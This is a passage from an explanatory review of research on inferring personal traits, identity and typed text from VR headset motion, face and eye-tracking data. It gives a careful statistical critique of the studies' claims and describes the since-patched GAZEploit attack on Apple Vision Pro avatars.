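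P(at least 17 right) = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

The probability of getting at least 16 answers right by luck is 0.006. It is 0.02 for at least 15, 0.13 for at least 13 and 0.25 for at least 12. Luck could therefore easily explain the results for sex and physical disability. Only six of the 45 traits had at least 16 right answers, the number needed for a probability below 0.01, and three of those six concerned the player's equipment.

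If a model could not infer any of 45 traits, about two would still pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 45 ≈ 0.0011. Age and income, each with a p-value of 0.0013, just miss it. Two traits pass, both about equipment. The correction is strict, and a narrow miss is no reason to think that motion reveals nothing about age. But 20 people per trait are too few to support a claim about 37 traits.

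The reported accuracy for age may also be too high because of how the researchers chose the model. In the May version, they compared five kinds of model on age. The Transformer scored 85%, two others scored 75% and the remaining two scored 65%. With 20 people, the best model got four more right than the worst. The reported result for age is also 85%, so the researchers seem to have chosen the Transformer partly by its score on the same people they used to report its accuracy.

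### Why 100 recordings of one person are not 100 tests

The figure of 37 came from counting recordings instead of people, which gave the researchers far more trials. With enough trials, even a tiny advantage over guessing becomes statistically significant.

The number of trials also seems to be wrong. For an accuracy of 50.95%, the May version gives a probability of 0.0037, which matches a calculation with 20,000 recordings. But 20 people with at most 100 recordings each provide at most 2,000. With 2,000 recordings, the probability for the same accuracy is about 0.20. After this correction, 31 traits pass the 0.01 threshold instead of 37.

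Even 31 is too many, because the calculation treats every recording as a fresh coin toss, although a model's mistakes about one person tend to recur across that person's recordings, as the results for country suggested. Statisticians describe the effect with a correlation r, which is 0 if the model's success on one recording is unrelated to its success on the same person's others, and 1 if all of a person's recordings go right or wrong together. For n people with m recordings each, the number of independent trials to which the data are equivalent is roughly:

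effective trials = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 20 people and 100 recordings each, a correlation of only 0.1 between recordings from the same person makes the 2,000 trials equivalent to about 183 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 40, and at 1 to 20, one for each person.

The May results suggest that the recordings are substantially correlated. The model correctly identified whether the player had practised dance in only 43% of recordings. If the 2,000 recordings were independent, a model with no ability would typically score within about one percentage point of 50%, and the odds of scoring seven points below would be less than one in a billion. If the test amounts to something closer to 20 independent trials, the typical error is 11 points and a score of 43% is unremarkable. Chance can also push a score above 50%, where the error looks like success.

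### The June revision

In the revised version, Nair and colleagues tested 50 traits with a stronger procedure. They held back 20 people from each group, using half as a validation set to decide when to stop training and the other half, again 20 people in total, as the test set. They repeated this three to seven times with new random divisions, which produced 60 to 140 test results per trait. They also based their headline claim on per-person results this time. Thirty-three traits passed the 0.01 threshold and eight more passed 0.05, and these 41 traits are the source of the claim that motion reveals "over 40" attributes.

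Most of the headline accuracies fell, as one would expect when a larger test replaces a small one. Income fell furthest.

| Trait | Per recording, May | Per recording, June | Per person, May | Per person, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 71% | 64.9% | 85% | 78.3% |
| Income | 61% | 55.0% | 85% | 68.8% |
| Sex | 59% | 56.5% | 65% | 63.0% |
| Physical disability | 57% | 54.5% | 60% | 62.0% |
| Mental disability | about chance | 52.6% | about chance | 63.0% |
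| Political orientation | about chance | 53.5% | about chance | 58.0% |

The next table shows more of the June results. The last column is the probability that coin tosses would do at least as well, calculated from the number of right answers.

| Trait | Correct per recording | Correct per person | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of gripping the controller | 85.9% | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | below 0.001 |
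| Height | 76.5% | 52 of 60 (86.7%) | below 0.001 |
| Weight | 73.6% | 51 of 60 (85.0%) | below 0.001 |
| Country | 60.3% | 49 of 60 (81.7%) | below 0.001 |
| Age | 64.9% | 47 of 60 (78.3%) | below 0.001 |
| Marital status | 60.2% | 44 of 60 (73.3%) | below 0.001 |
| Income | 55.0% | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | below 0.001 |
| Ethnicity | 59.7% | 42 of 60 (70.0%) | 0.0013 |
| Playing while intoxicated | 55.9% | 64 of 100 (64.0%) | 0.003 |
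| Sex | 56.5% | 63 of 100 (63.0%) | 0.006 |
| Mental disability or condition | 52.6% | 63 of 100 (63.0%) | 0.006 |
| Physical disability or condition | 54.5% | 62 of 100 (62.0%) | 0.010 |
| Education | 57.1% | 48 of 80 (60.0%) | 0.046 |
| Political orientation | 53.5% | 58 of 100 (58.0%) | 0.067 |
| COVID-19 in the past year | 54.4% | 55 of 100 (55.0%) | 0.18 |
| Colour blindness | 50.4% | 52 of 100 (52.0%) | 0.38 |

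The COVID-19 row shows how misleading a count of recordings can be. Being right about 54.4% of 10,000 recordings looks like overwhelming evidence, but being right about 55 of 100 people could easily be chance. Nair and colleagues attribute such gaps in the strength of the evidence largely to sample size, since there were 100 times more recordings than people. The larger count does explain the gap arithmetically, but the extra recordings come from the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

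Some probabilities in the June version are slightly too low. For political orientation, it gives 0.044, the chance of at least 59 right answers, but the model had 58. The correct figure is 0.067, so 40 traits meet the 0.05 threshold instead of 41.

The repetitions also did not always bring in new people. The test for the distance between the eyes drew on 67 players but produced 80 results, so the researchers must have tested some players more than once. The question of whether someone had played other VR rhythm games is a more extreme case. Only 27 people answered yes, but the 80 test results required 40 from this group. Each repetition held back 20 of them for testing, which left at most seven for training.

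The number of repetitions is another concern. All 19 traits with a per-person accuracy of at least 70% had three repetitions, and all 31 below that had between four and seven. Nair and colleagues do not explain why. If they kept adding repetitions to the weaker traits until the results looked clear, a trait was more likely to pass the threshold by chance, and the true probabilities are higher than those in the table.

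Dividing 0.05 by 50 tests gives a threshold of 0.001. If one ignores the repeated people, 19 traits pass it:

- seven describe the body (height, weight, foot size, both arm lengths, wingspan and handedness)
- three concern equipment or how the player holds it
- four reflect experience with games or sport
- five are social or demographic (age, country, income, employment and marital status)

Ethnicity, sex and both health questions drop out. Sex can probably still be inferred to some degree, since much earlier laboratory studies found that it could. This kind of data provides no similar support for the health questions, and whether headset sensors can detect particular illnesses is a question for medical studies.

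Nair and colleagues also fed random inputs to the trained models and found that the accuracies across all 50 traits differed significantly from the real ones (p < 0.0001). This supports the general claim that motion data contains personal information, but it cannot show which traits can be inferred. A more informative check would shuffle the answers among the players, for example by giving each player someone else's income, and repeat the training and testing many times. The repeated recordings would then affect the shuffled results just as they affect the real ones.

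### What a 62% guess is worth

The June figures reached the public in August 2023, when *A.I. can use VR headset data to predict users' personal data* (Counts, 2023) reported that researchers had worked out height, weight, foot size and country with more than 80% accuracy from the data of 1,000 people. The weight test involved only 98 players and the foot size test 91, and both left out people of middling size. Nair told Counts that age, gender, ethnicity and country were the easy traits, and that "even things like political preference can be guessed". In the June table, however, sex was among the harder traits, at 63%, and political preference was among the hardest.

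The balanced groups also make the guesses look more useful than they would be in practice. About 15.5% of the respondents reported a physical disability or condition. Suppose the model is right 62% of the time, both for people with a condition and for people without one. Among 1,000 players, it would flag 96 of the 155 with a condition and 321 of the 845 without one. Only 23% of the flagged people would have a condition, compared with 15.5% of people picked at random.

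Such a guess is nearly worthless for a decision about one person, and acting on guesses like it would mean treating hundreds of healthy people as ill. Advertisers can profit from weaker signals, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs little. Nair and colleagues point out that social media platforms have used traits such as political orientation to target advertising. The age guesses, which were right 78% of the time, would be useful for this.

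### Income or age?

Some of the inferred traits cannot plausibly affect how a person moves. In the June version, the model distinguished laptop owners from desktop owners 70% of the time and identified a player's version of Windows 65% of the time. If these results are more than luck, the model must be detecting something else associated with the computer, such as the headset or the player's age.

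Nair and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think employment and marital status probably can't be observed directly in motion but correlate with age, which can. This explanation is especially plausible for their sample, in which a high income or a marriage is largely a sign of being older. Most respondents were students, 64% of those who stated their income earned less than $10,000 a year, and only 63 people had ever married.

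A short calculation shows how far age alone could take a model. Let *a* be its accuracy at placing people in an older or a younger group, *s* the share of high earners who are older, and *t* the share of low earners who are older. If the model simply calls every apparently older player a high earner, its accuracy on a balanced test is:

accuracy on income = 0.5 + (2a − 1) × (s − t) / 2

If 90% of high earners but only 40% of low earners are older, the formula turns the June accuracy for age, 78%, into an accuracy of 64% for income. The researchers measured 69% for income on 80 test results, where an error of five points either way is normal. A model that predicted income only from age could therefore have produced a result very close to theirs.

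Comparing high and low earners of the same age could separate the two explanations, but only 34 survey respondents earned $100,000 or more. If ten of them were in the May test set, at most 24 remained for training. Nair and colleagues published the correlations between all pairs of traits, but no comparison matched by age.

The model could also infer some traits indirectly, from a player's equipment. The researchers did not convert the recordings to a common frame rate, and the same swing covers less distance between frames at 144 frames a second than at 60. The model could therefore learn to recognise the type of headset from the spacing of the data. It identified the headset group 77% of the time and the controller group 85%. Headsets differ in price, and Nair suggests that an observer could estimate a player's wealth from the type of headset, the power of the computer and the size of the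 room.

Nair and colleagues reply that the ability to infer such things from motion is concerning "regardless of the cause". This is right for the person being observed, since someone who wants to keep their income private is no better off if a company guessed it from their age than if it found a direct sign of wealth in their movements.

How far the results extend depends on whether the model is guessing income from age. The link between age and income in a group of students and young workers would be weaker among working adults, and could reverse if many of the older players were retired. A model trained on BeatLeader users might then make wrong guesses with high confidence. It would also tend to be wrong about people who are unusual for their age, such as a 45-year-old student. If an observer already has a player's date of birth from their account, an income guess based on age adds no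 new information.

How the model infers income also affects which protections would work. If it infers income from age, software that disguises signs of age would hide income as well. If it relies on the headset's frame rate, converting all recordings to one rate would easily remove that clue, while altering the player's movements would not help.

Nair and colleagues also note that all the recordings come from practised players of one game, as in their identification study. Jarin and colleagues later studied several consumer apps, but with far fewer participants.

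## Profiling with body, eye, hand and face tracking together

The Beat Saber recordings cover only head and hand movements in a single game. In VR ProfiLens, Jarin and colleagues had 20 people use ten popular apps while a Meta Quest Pro also recorded their eyes, fingers and faces.

### Ten apps and 29 attributes

The researchers chose the apps from the most played VR titles on the PC game store Steam and sorted them into seven kinds. Rec Room and VRChat are social apps, DCS World and X-Plane 11 are flight simulators, and Job Simulator and Tabletop Simulator involve picking up and moving objects. The other four kinds have one app each: Beat Saber, Gorilla Tag (players push themselves along with their hands), No Man's Sky (shooting) and Elven Assassin (archery).

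Each participant used every app first with controllers and then with bare hands. Every app yielded five to six minutes of data for each of four signals: body motion (headset telemetry plus the controllers' speeds), finger joints, facial expression and gaze direction. The sessions took three to four hours per person.

The researchers compiled 48 attributes from California's privacy law, advertising categories, and work on identity theft, harassment and VR. They surveyed participants about all 48 and modelled 29. Some of the others couldn't be modelled because everyone gave the same answer. No participant reported a disability, and all were graduates in computer science or electrical engineering. Half declined to state their political orientation. The researchers also dropped income, although participants were evenly split around $40,000. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether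 motion reveals income or only age.

As in the museum experiment, the researchers cut the recordings into one-second blocks and summarised each reading with five statistics. Facial expression gave 320 values per block and gaze gave 46. They used random forests and LightGBM for attributes with two possible answers, and a random forest that outputs a number for measurements such as height. They built a separate model for each combination of attribute, sensor type and kind of app, trained each on 16 people and tested it on the other four, then rotated the groups. This produced 812 scores for single sensors.

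### Which sensors and apps revealed most

The table shows nine of the 29 attributes. Each range gives the lowest and highest F1 scores across the kinds of app. The third column gives the F1 score for assigning everyone the most common answer, assuming the score measures how well a model detects that answer. The shares exclude people who did not respond.

| Attribute | Most common answer | F1 for always giving it | Body motion | Finger joints | Face | Gaze |
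|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55% male | 71% | 65–94% | 61–87% | 65–78% | 55–66% |
| Age | 65% under 30 | 79% | 63–70% | 63–83% | 65–88% | 39–63% |
| Ethnicity (Asian or other) | 65% Asian | 79% | 51–73% | 61–80% | 78–86% | 42–69% |
| Marital status | 65% unmarried | 79% | 42–63% | 52–82% | 40–55% | 42–60% |
| Physical fitness | 50% each | 67% | 65–86% | 63–82% | 45–65% | 38–67% |
| Fear of heights | 53% no | 69% | 59–81% | 65–85% | 55–73% | 37–62% |
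| Motion sickness | 68% no | 81% | 45–70% | 53–89% | 40–55% | 42–54% |
| Stress | 76% yes | 87% | 81–90% | 72–90% | 82–94% | 46–69% |
| Organised or not | 80% organised | 89% | 70–95% | 67–90% | 76–97% | 48–66% |

With body motion, height, reaction time and frequent social media use also reached 90% or more in at least one kind of app, while introversion and the need for glasses never passed 65%.

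Averaged over all attributes and apps, finger joints scored 71%, body motion 69%, facial expression 64% and gaze 52%. The best sensor depended on the attribute. Face tracking was clearly ahead for ethnicity and gave the highest age score, 88% in the social apps. Jaw, lip and chin movements not linked to an emotion were important for age in most kinds of app.

The mean score differed little between kinds of app. With body motion, it ran from 66% in the shooting game to 72% in the social apps. Body-motion scores for single attributes differed much more. The score for gender was 94% in Beat Saber, 92% in archery and 90% in shooting, but only 65% in the flight simulators, where people sit. The score for height fell from 100% in Beat Saber to 44% in the simulators. In the social, rhythm, shooting and archery apps, the headset's highest position was among the most important features for predicting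 gender. The models therefore seem to have inferred gender largely from height, and would tend to misjudge tall women and short men.

A model that depends on such a cue is also easy to mislead. *Vulnerability of machine learning models for gender recognition in Virtual Reality* (2026) tested more than a hundred ways of altering VR motion data. Consistent changes to a person's overall movement or measurements often caused the gender models to misclassify people, while small local noise had little effect.

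The results for fear of heights don't clearly show that an app can bring out a trait. Finger joints gave 85% in the flight simulators and 65% in the shooting game, but body motion gave 81% both in the flight simulators and in the apps where people moved office objects and chess pieces.

### Why the highest scores are weak evidence

The attributes with the highest scores are mostly those with the most lopsided answers. Thirteen of the 17 people who answered the stress question said yes, so a program that always output "yes" could get an F1 score of 87%. Predictions from body motion averaged 86%. For being organised, they also averaged 86%, while always giving the same answer could get 89%.

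The comparison is uncertain because Jarin and colleagues do not state how they averaged the F1 score, and they give no baseline. A model that learned nothing from gaze would tend to call almost everyone organised and score near 89%, yet the gaze models scored 48% to 66%. The researchers may therefore have averaged the score over both answers, in which case always answering "organised" would score only 44%. But a score of 95% would then mean that the models very reliably recognised disorganised people they had not been trained on. Only four of the 20 participants called themselves disorganised, so a model tested on one of them had at most three others to learn from, which seems too few for such a high score.

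The study's risk scale has a similar problem. It rates any F1 score from 50% to 70% as a "moderate" risk and any score of 80% or more as a high risk, regardless of the score that guessing would achieve.

The scores also count seconds rather than people, and seconds from the same person are not independent, just as recordings from the same Beat Saber player are not. If a model misjudges one of the 20 participants throughout, accuracy drops by five points, which is more than the gap between 90% and 94%. Chance matters more when there are many results to choose from. If each of the 812 scores came from tossing a coin for each of 20 people, about 17 would reach at least 75%.

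Estimates counted as correct if they were within five centimetres for height or five pounds (2.3 kilograms) for weight. The participants were 154 to 190 centimetres tall. If their heights were spread evenly, always answering 172 would be right for about 28% of them. The 100% accuracy for height in Beat Saber is far above that, as expected, since the headset's height depends on the wearer's.

The weight scores are harder to explain. In the object-handling apps, body motion gave 73% for weight but only 52% for height. People of the same height often differ in weight by much more than 2.3 kilograms, and it is unclear which movements could reveal a stranger's weight so precisely.

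Some rows in the results tables also look like copying errors. In the gaze results, the scores for height and weight are identical in six of the seven kinds of app. The physical fitness scores for combined body, face and gaze data are identical to the gaze-only scores.

Some of the answers gave limited information. For stress, participants reported whether they had felt it during the study. A model that predicts this answer has not detected a medical condition. It has not detected a change in mood either, because each person gave one answer for all ten apps.

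The gender result holds up best against these doubts. Participants were split almost evenly between the two answers, the average score from body motion was 83%, and the scores fell where one would expect. The result also agrees with earlier laboratory work.

### Age and gender from a robot-control task

*You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset* (Tricomi, Nenna and colleagues, 2023) inferred only age and gender, but with somewhat larger groups and a better-defined test. It also identified individual participants, with F1 scores of up to 97% in VR and 80% in augmented reality. The team reused recordings from two of its earlier experiments. In one, 35 people wearing an HTC Vive Pro Eye headset guided a virtual robot arm to pick up a bolt and put it in a box. They either pressed buttons or grasped the robot and moved it by hand, and in some rounds they added up numbers at the same time. In the other,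 34 people walked outdoors to virtual landmarks wearing Microsoft HoloLens, an augmented reality headset that recorded only head position and rotation.

The researchers averaged the F1 score over both answers, so a model gained little by always guessing the more common one. They trained and tested the models on different people and repeated each test five times. They replaced the headset's height with changes in height, so the models could not simply learn that taller people are more often men. Each test still involved only about seven people in VR, and the researchers scored predictions for single actions rather than for people.

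In VR, the best score for age was 90%, when people moved the robot by hand while doing sums. The best score for gender was 82%, when they pointed at a virtual keyboard, and gender scores for the other actions ranged from 60% to 74%. In the outdoor experiment, scores for age were 40% to 49%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and scores for gender were at most 60%.

The composition of the groups explains much of the result for age. The VR group consisted of 21 young adults aged 30 or younger and 14 people over 50, according to the study's preprint, *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset* (2022). Outdoors, the model had to separate people aged 19 to 24 from people aged 25 to 29, and failed. In VR ProfiLens, whose participants were 20 to 40 years old, predicting from body motion whether someone was under 30 gave scores of 63% to 70%. Motion may help distinguish people decades apart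 in age but be of little use for people a few years apart.

The two studies got very different results when predicting age from eye data alone. Tricomi and colleagues scored 77% to 87%, depending on the action, while the gaze models in VR ProfiLens scored 39% to 63%. The wider range of ages probably accounts for some of the difference. Tricomi's team also used pupil size and eyelid openness without gaze direction, while Jarin's team used the position and direction of each eye without pupil or eyelid data. A weak result for gaze direction therefore does not show that eye tracking in general reveals little.

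### How much combining sensors adds

Ibragimov and colleagues list the lack of evaluation across several kinds of motion data as a gap in the field, and these two studies provide some of the few direct measurements. Jarin and colleagues report that adding facial expression to body motion raised scores by 8 to 30% for fear of heights, motion sickness and some interests and behaviours. Those gains are relative to body motion alone, although face tracking was already the better sensor for many attributes.

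The combination scored an average of 4.9 points higher than body motion alone, but only 0.9 points higher than whichever of the two sensors did better for the same attribute and kind of app. Across the study's 203 such cases (29 attributes in seven kinds of app), the combination scored higher than the better sensor in 97, lower in 78 and the same in 28. Comparing it with the better sensor somewhat understates the benefit of combining them, because an observer would not always know in advance which sensor to trust.

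Combining sensors improved the predictions for a few attributes. In the social apps, the score for predicting motion sickness rose from 45% with either sensor to 75% with both, and the combination beat each sensor alone in all seven kinds of app. But 75% is still below the 81% that always guessing the same answer could reach on the more generous reading of the F1 score. For ethnicity, the combination scored three points lower on average than the face alone.

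The average score was 73% with or without gaze added to body motion and facial expression, excluding the faulty fitness row. But individual scores changed a lot, such as the score for being organised in Gorilla Tag, which fell from 74% to 47% when the researchers added gaze. Such large changes suggest that many differences of 10 or even 20 points in these tables are noise.

The robot-control study allows the same comparison. The single-sensor and combined scores below come from the preprint *You Can’t Hide Behind Your Headset*. The sensors are head position, head rotation, eyes, controller position and controller rotation.

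| What the person was doing | Age, best single sensor | Age, all sensors | Gender, best single sensor | Gender, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the robot | 80% (eyes) | 77% | 62% (head position) | 60% |
| Watching, with sums | 79% (controllers) | 83% | 63% (eyes) | 63% |
| Pointing at a keyboard | 86% (eyes) | 88% | 71% (eyes) | 82% |
| Using buttons | 78% (eyes) | 70% | 63% (head position) | 62% |
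| Using buttons, with sums | 83% (eyes) | 81% | 67% (eyes) | 74% |
| Moving the robot by hand | 85% (controller rotation) | 82% | 63% (head rotation) | 66% |
| Moving it by hand, with sums | 90% (controller position) | 90% | 66% (eyes) | 66% |

For age, the full set of sensors did slightly worse on average than the best single one. For gender, it did about three points better, mostly because of an 11-point gain on the pointing task. That gain is uncertain, since the pointing score had a standard deviation of about nine points across repetitions.

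The gains may be small because the sensors carry overlapping information. Another plausible reason is that the training data came from only 16 people. Extra sensors add hundreds of values per second, so a model can easily find a pattern that fits those 16 people and nobody else. A larger study might therefore find a bigger benefit from combining sensors.

Neither study tested finger joints together with any other sensor. VR ProfiLens took its finger data from the bare-handed part of each session and its body motion data from the part with controllers. Finger joints had the highest average score of the four sensor types, and a headset that tracks bare hands by default would supply head and finger movements at the same time.

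## What eye tracking reveals

Gaze was the weakest of the four signals in VR ProfiLens, with an average F1 score of 52%, but that study used only the position and direction of the eyes, from 20 people. Other researchers have recorded thousands of people, or looked for something narrower than a personal trait, such as which key someone is about to press. In some of these experiments participants followed a dot that the researchers moved, while in others they typed, browsed or looked around as they liked. This difference matters a lot for gaze data, because the scene largely determines where people look.

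### From an infrared image to a gaze direction

An eye tracker in a headset shines invisible infrared light onto each eye and films the eye with a small camera near the lens. In the image, the pupil is a dark disc, and the light leaves bright reflections on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. When the eye turns, the pupil moves much further than the reflections do, so software can calculate the eye's direction from the distance between them. If the headset slips slightly, the pupil and the reflections shift together, so the error stays small.

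In *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) distinguish the eye's optical axis from its visual axis. The optical axis passes through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil, and a tracker can estimate it for anyone. The visual axis is the true line of sight, which runs from the fovea (the spot on the retina with the sharpest vision) to the object being looked at. The camera cannot see the fovea, so the tracker has to be calibrated. The wearer looks at a few targets in known positions, and the software learns how the two axes differ for that person.

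Software uses the speed of the eye to separate fixations from saccades. The sequence of the two is the scan path. Many trackers also measure pupil size and how open the eyelids are, and they use eyelid openness to detect blinks. The headset that Lohr and colleagues used took 72 readings a second, so it caught only two or three points of a small saccade, which lasts about 30 milliseconds.

### Recognising people by their eyes

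Lohr and colleagues used eye movement recordings of 9,202 people aged 13 to 88, supplied by Meta. The largest public collection of eye movements from a headset covers 407 people. Participants in the Meta recordings came to a special facility and followed a single target for much of a 20-minute session, with a staff member nearby to keep them on task.

The researchers trained a neural network on 6,747 people to turn five-second pieces of eye movement into embeddings, as Schach and colleagues did with body movement. They tested it on the remaining 2,455 people by comparing two 20-second recordings of each person watching a jumping dot. The best version had an equal error rate of 0.04%. When set to accept a stranger only once in 50,000 attempts, it rejected the right person 2.4% of the time. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, allows 3%.

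The result depended heavily on which data the network received. The table gives equal error rates.

| Data from the eye tracker | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One eye, visual axis | 8.53% | 24.21% |
| Both eyes, visual axis | 3.73% | 13.14% |
| Both eyes, optical axis | 7.93% | 22.21% |
| Both eyes, difference between the axes | 0.27% | 1.23% |
| Both eyes, both axes | 0.08% | 0.46% |
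| Both eyes, both axes, longer training | 0.04% | 0.18% |

The difference between the axes was enough to recognise people almost perfectly. That difference comes from the calibration and reflects the shape of the eye more than the way someone moves it. The test probably also overstates how well it identifies people, because each person was calibrated only once and the result was used in both of the recordings being compared. Any calibration error would therefore have appeared in both and helped the system match them. Lohr and colleagues acknowledge that a second calibration could give different values, and that their figures may be optimistic because all of a person's data came from one session.

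An app that receives only the line of sight could identify people much less reliably. With longer training, the network reached an equal error rate of 2.99% on that data. At that rate, comparing one recording with 55,541 others, the size of the Beat Saber pool, would produce about 1,660 false matches. Head and hand motion identified the right Beat Saber player 94% of the time.

Lohr and colleagues found that checking one claimed identity from gaze stayed equally accurate in pools of 250 to 5,000 people, while searching for an unknown person became harder as the pool grew. They conclude that gaze alone cannot identify people in a large enough pool, and roughly estimate that their system would do no better than guessing among 148,000. That estimate deserves little weight, because they extended a curve fitted to pools of up to 5,000 people about 30 times further, and any falling curve of the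 shape they chose eventually reaches zero. The model in that test was also much weaker than their best one. When set to wrongly accept 1 in 50,000 impostors, it rejected about 71% of the right people.

They also describe gaze recognition as independent of the task, because the error rate was the same whether people followed a jumping dot or a gliding one. But both tasks involved following a dot, and the system only compared recordings of the same task. Recognising someone who followed dots on one day and played a game on another would be a much harder test.

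*Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) found that the same network design did worse on smaller datasets, with an equal error rate of 7.34% on GazeBaseVR, the public collection of 407 people, and 6.67% on a private set of 96. According to *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025), GazeBaseVR covers 26 months and includes reading and watching videos. That makes it closer to everyday viewing than the Meta recordings, although the researchers still chose the tasks. More training data also reduced errors in the study by Lohr and colleagues, where the error rate with the visual axis alone fell from 19.16% after training on 250 people to 4.07% after training on 6,000.

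Eye movements may stay recognisable for longer than Beat Saber swings. Lohr and colleagues cite earlier research by Lohr and Komogortsev, which found that eye-movement signatures stayed stable for up to three years. Lohr and colleagues' own study used only one session, so it cannot confirm this for headsets.

A network trained only to tell people apart can also encode their traits. Khan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict gender from the network's embeddings, and the best were right 65.5% of the time on GazeBaseVR and 65.8% on the private set. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right about 53% and 57% of the time. Accuracy reached 77.8% on GazeBase, a dataset recorded with a laboratory eye tracker and a screen. These figures are slightly generous because Khan and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier and reported the best. A different network gave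 only 56.9% on the private set, no better than always answering "man".

### Mental effort and the size of the pupil

The pupil widens slightly when a person concentrates, and psychologists have long used this as a measure of mental effort. But it also narrows in bright light, by much more. Yilmaz, Karadeniz and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Cognitive Load From Visual Reflexes*, measured the light response by alternating bright and dark displays in a headset. It averaged 1.52 millimetres over 22 sessions, while the response to a hard mental task is usually less than half a millimetre. When a player walks out of a virtual cave into sunlight, their pupils can therefore change three times as much as they would during difficult mental arithmetic, even if their mental effort stays the same.

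To isolate the effect of effort on the pupil, Yilmaz and colleagues held brightness constant and changed only what participants heard. Few games would keep brightness constant, so other researchers subtract the effect of light. *To Shelter or Not To Shelter* (2024), a VR study of how people react to a tornado, recorded each participant for a minute while they sat calmly and the light varied, then subtracted the expected light response and the person's baseline from later readings. In *Multimodal Psychophysiological Assessment of Craving in Patients With Alcohol Dependence*, the software combined the brightness of the picture in the headset with a model of the light reflex and the delay before the pupil reacts.

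An app developer is well placed to make this correction because the app draws the scene and can calculate its brightness, whereas smart glasses would have to estimate the light around the wearer with a camera. In either case, misjudging a 1.5-millimetre response to light by a third would produce an error as large as the biggest change that effort usually causes. Viewing distance also affects pupil size. Pielage, Zekveld and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil near response is short lasting and intact in virtual reality*, found that pupils narrow when people look from a far object to a near one inside a headset, just as they do outside it.

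Even a perfectly corrected measurement is ambiguous, since fear, surprise and excitement also widen the pupil. Timing can help separate these causes if the observer knows what just happened in the scene.

The headset studies of effort are small and preliminary. *C-LISTEN* (2026), a pilot study of navigation in VR with different background sounds, found that in two of its sound conditions, classical music and natural sounds, pupils were larger when mental load was higher. Nasri, Kosa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Eye Tracking to Detect Cognitive Load in Complex Virtual Reality Training*, trained two kinds of model to predict people's own ratings of their effort during manufacturing training from pupil size and fixation length, and described the work as ongoing. These results from small groups do not show that an app could measure a stranger's effort during an ordinary game.

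### What a long look means

Fixations are easier to measure than effort, and even a slow tracker can record them. A long fixation usually means someone is processing what they see more deeply. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026), a security study, describes a hypothetical virtual lobby that shows visitors messages about debt relief or rapid weight loss. If a visitor looked at the debt messages for much longer than at others, the developer might infer money worries and sell lenders access to that visitor. The researchers did not test this. A long look could also come from disapproval or idle curiosity, and people look longer at whatever is bright, moving or directly in front of them. An observer would need many comparisons, with the messages in different places, to infer much from a difference in viewing time.

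Claims that gaze reveals personality rest mostly on research without headsets. Maynard and colleagues list two studies that inferred personality traits from fixations and three that inferred preferences and interests, and note that none used an immersive setting. They expect the findings to carry over to immersive settings because the same processes of visual attention are at work. That is reasonable for inferring whether someone noticed an advertisement. Inferring personality is harder because it depends on small differences in looking habits, which a change of scene could easily hide.

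The evidence on sexual interest is thinner still. Researchers have mainly shown people erotic pictures or films in a laboratory and measured how long they looked or how far their pupils widened. A difference between two groups' averages is weak evidence about any one person, and the pupil measurements depend on pictures matched for brightness, which ordinary games don't provide. Ibragimov and colleagues found only three papers on headset attacks that infer behaviour, intentions or preferences, and their examples of that category are purchase intent and interest in products. A developer who guessed someone's orientation from where they looked in a game would have little evidence for the guess, but it could harm the person whether it was right or wrong. The clinical literature on diagnosing disease from eye movements is separate and much larger.

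### Reading typed text from an avatar's eyes

Typed text is a better target, because a keyboard's layout is known and every key press has one right answer. Apple Vision Pro wearers can type by looking at a key on a floating keyboard and tapping their fingers together. Apps do not receive the gaze data and cannot control the keyboard. But in a video call, other people see the wearer's Persona, a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with the wearer's own. *GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that a video of the Persona can reveal what the wearer types.

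The software estimated gaze direction from the image of the avatar's eyes. A neural network used the gaze and how open the eyes were to identify periods of typing, and moments of steady gaze marked likely key presses. The software then matched each of these moments to a position on the keyboard and ranked the nearest keys.

The study had 30 participants. Twenty-three of them joined a Zoom call, signed in to an account, sent messages, changed a passcode, watched a video, talked to people and played a game. In a separate experiment, 15 people typed sentences, including seven who had not done the Zoom tasks. These tasks are much closer to ordinary use than following dots, though participants had just recalibrated the eye tracker. The table shows how often the software found the right key in the Zoom tasks.

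| Text | Right on the first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of "over 80%" when the software gets five guesses per character. That is often enough to recover messages, because a dictionary rules out most combinations of guesses. The software correctly found the start and end of 1,215 typed words and identified 858 of them, after an average of 4.3 attempts each.

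Wang and colleagues calculate that five candidates per character would reduce a random password of 8 to 12 characters to between 390,000 and 240 million possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. The attack works only if the right character is always among the five. If errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.77⁸, or 12%, for eight characters and 0.77¹², or 4%, for twelve. Errors probably cluster in particular people, so the true chance for a typical recording may differ. The attacker would also need a way to test millions of passwords without a website blocking the attempts.

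Passcodes are shorter and easier to infer. The software got all six digits right on the first attempt for two of the participants' 24 different passcodes (8.3%) and within 32 attempts for six (25.0%). These rates are imprecise because the counts are small, but random guessing would take half a million attempts on average.

Wang and colleagues reported the flaw to Apple. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the headset now suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active. This hides the wearer's eyes during typing, when they reveal the most. The fix came with version 1.3 of the visionOS operating system, which Apple (2024) announced on 29 July 2024. At other times, the avatar still shows roughly where the wearer is looking, so another participant could try to estimate, for example, when the wearer turns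 from the call to another window.

### Estimating gaze without permission

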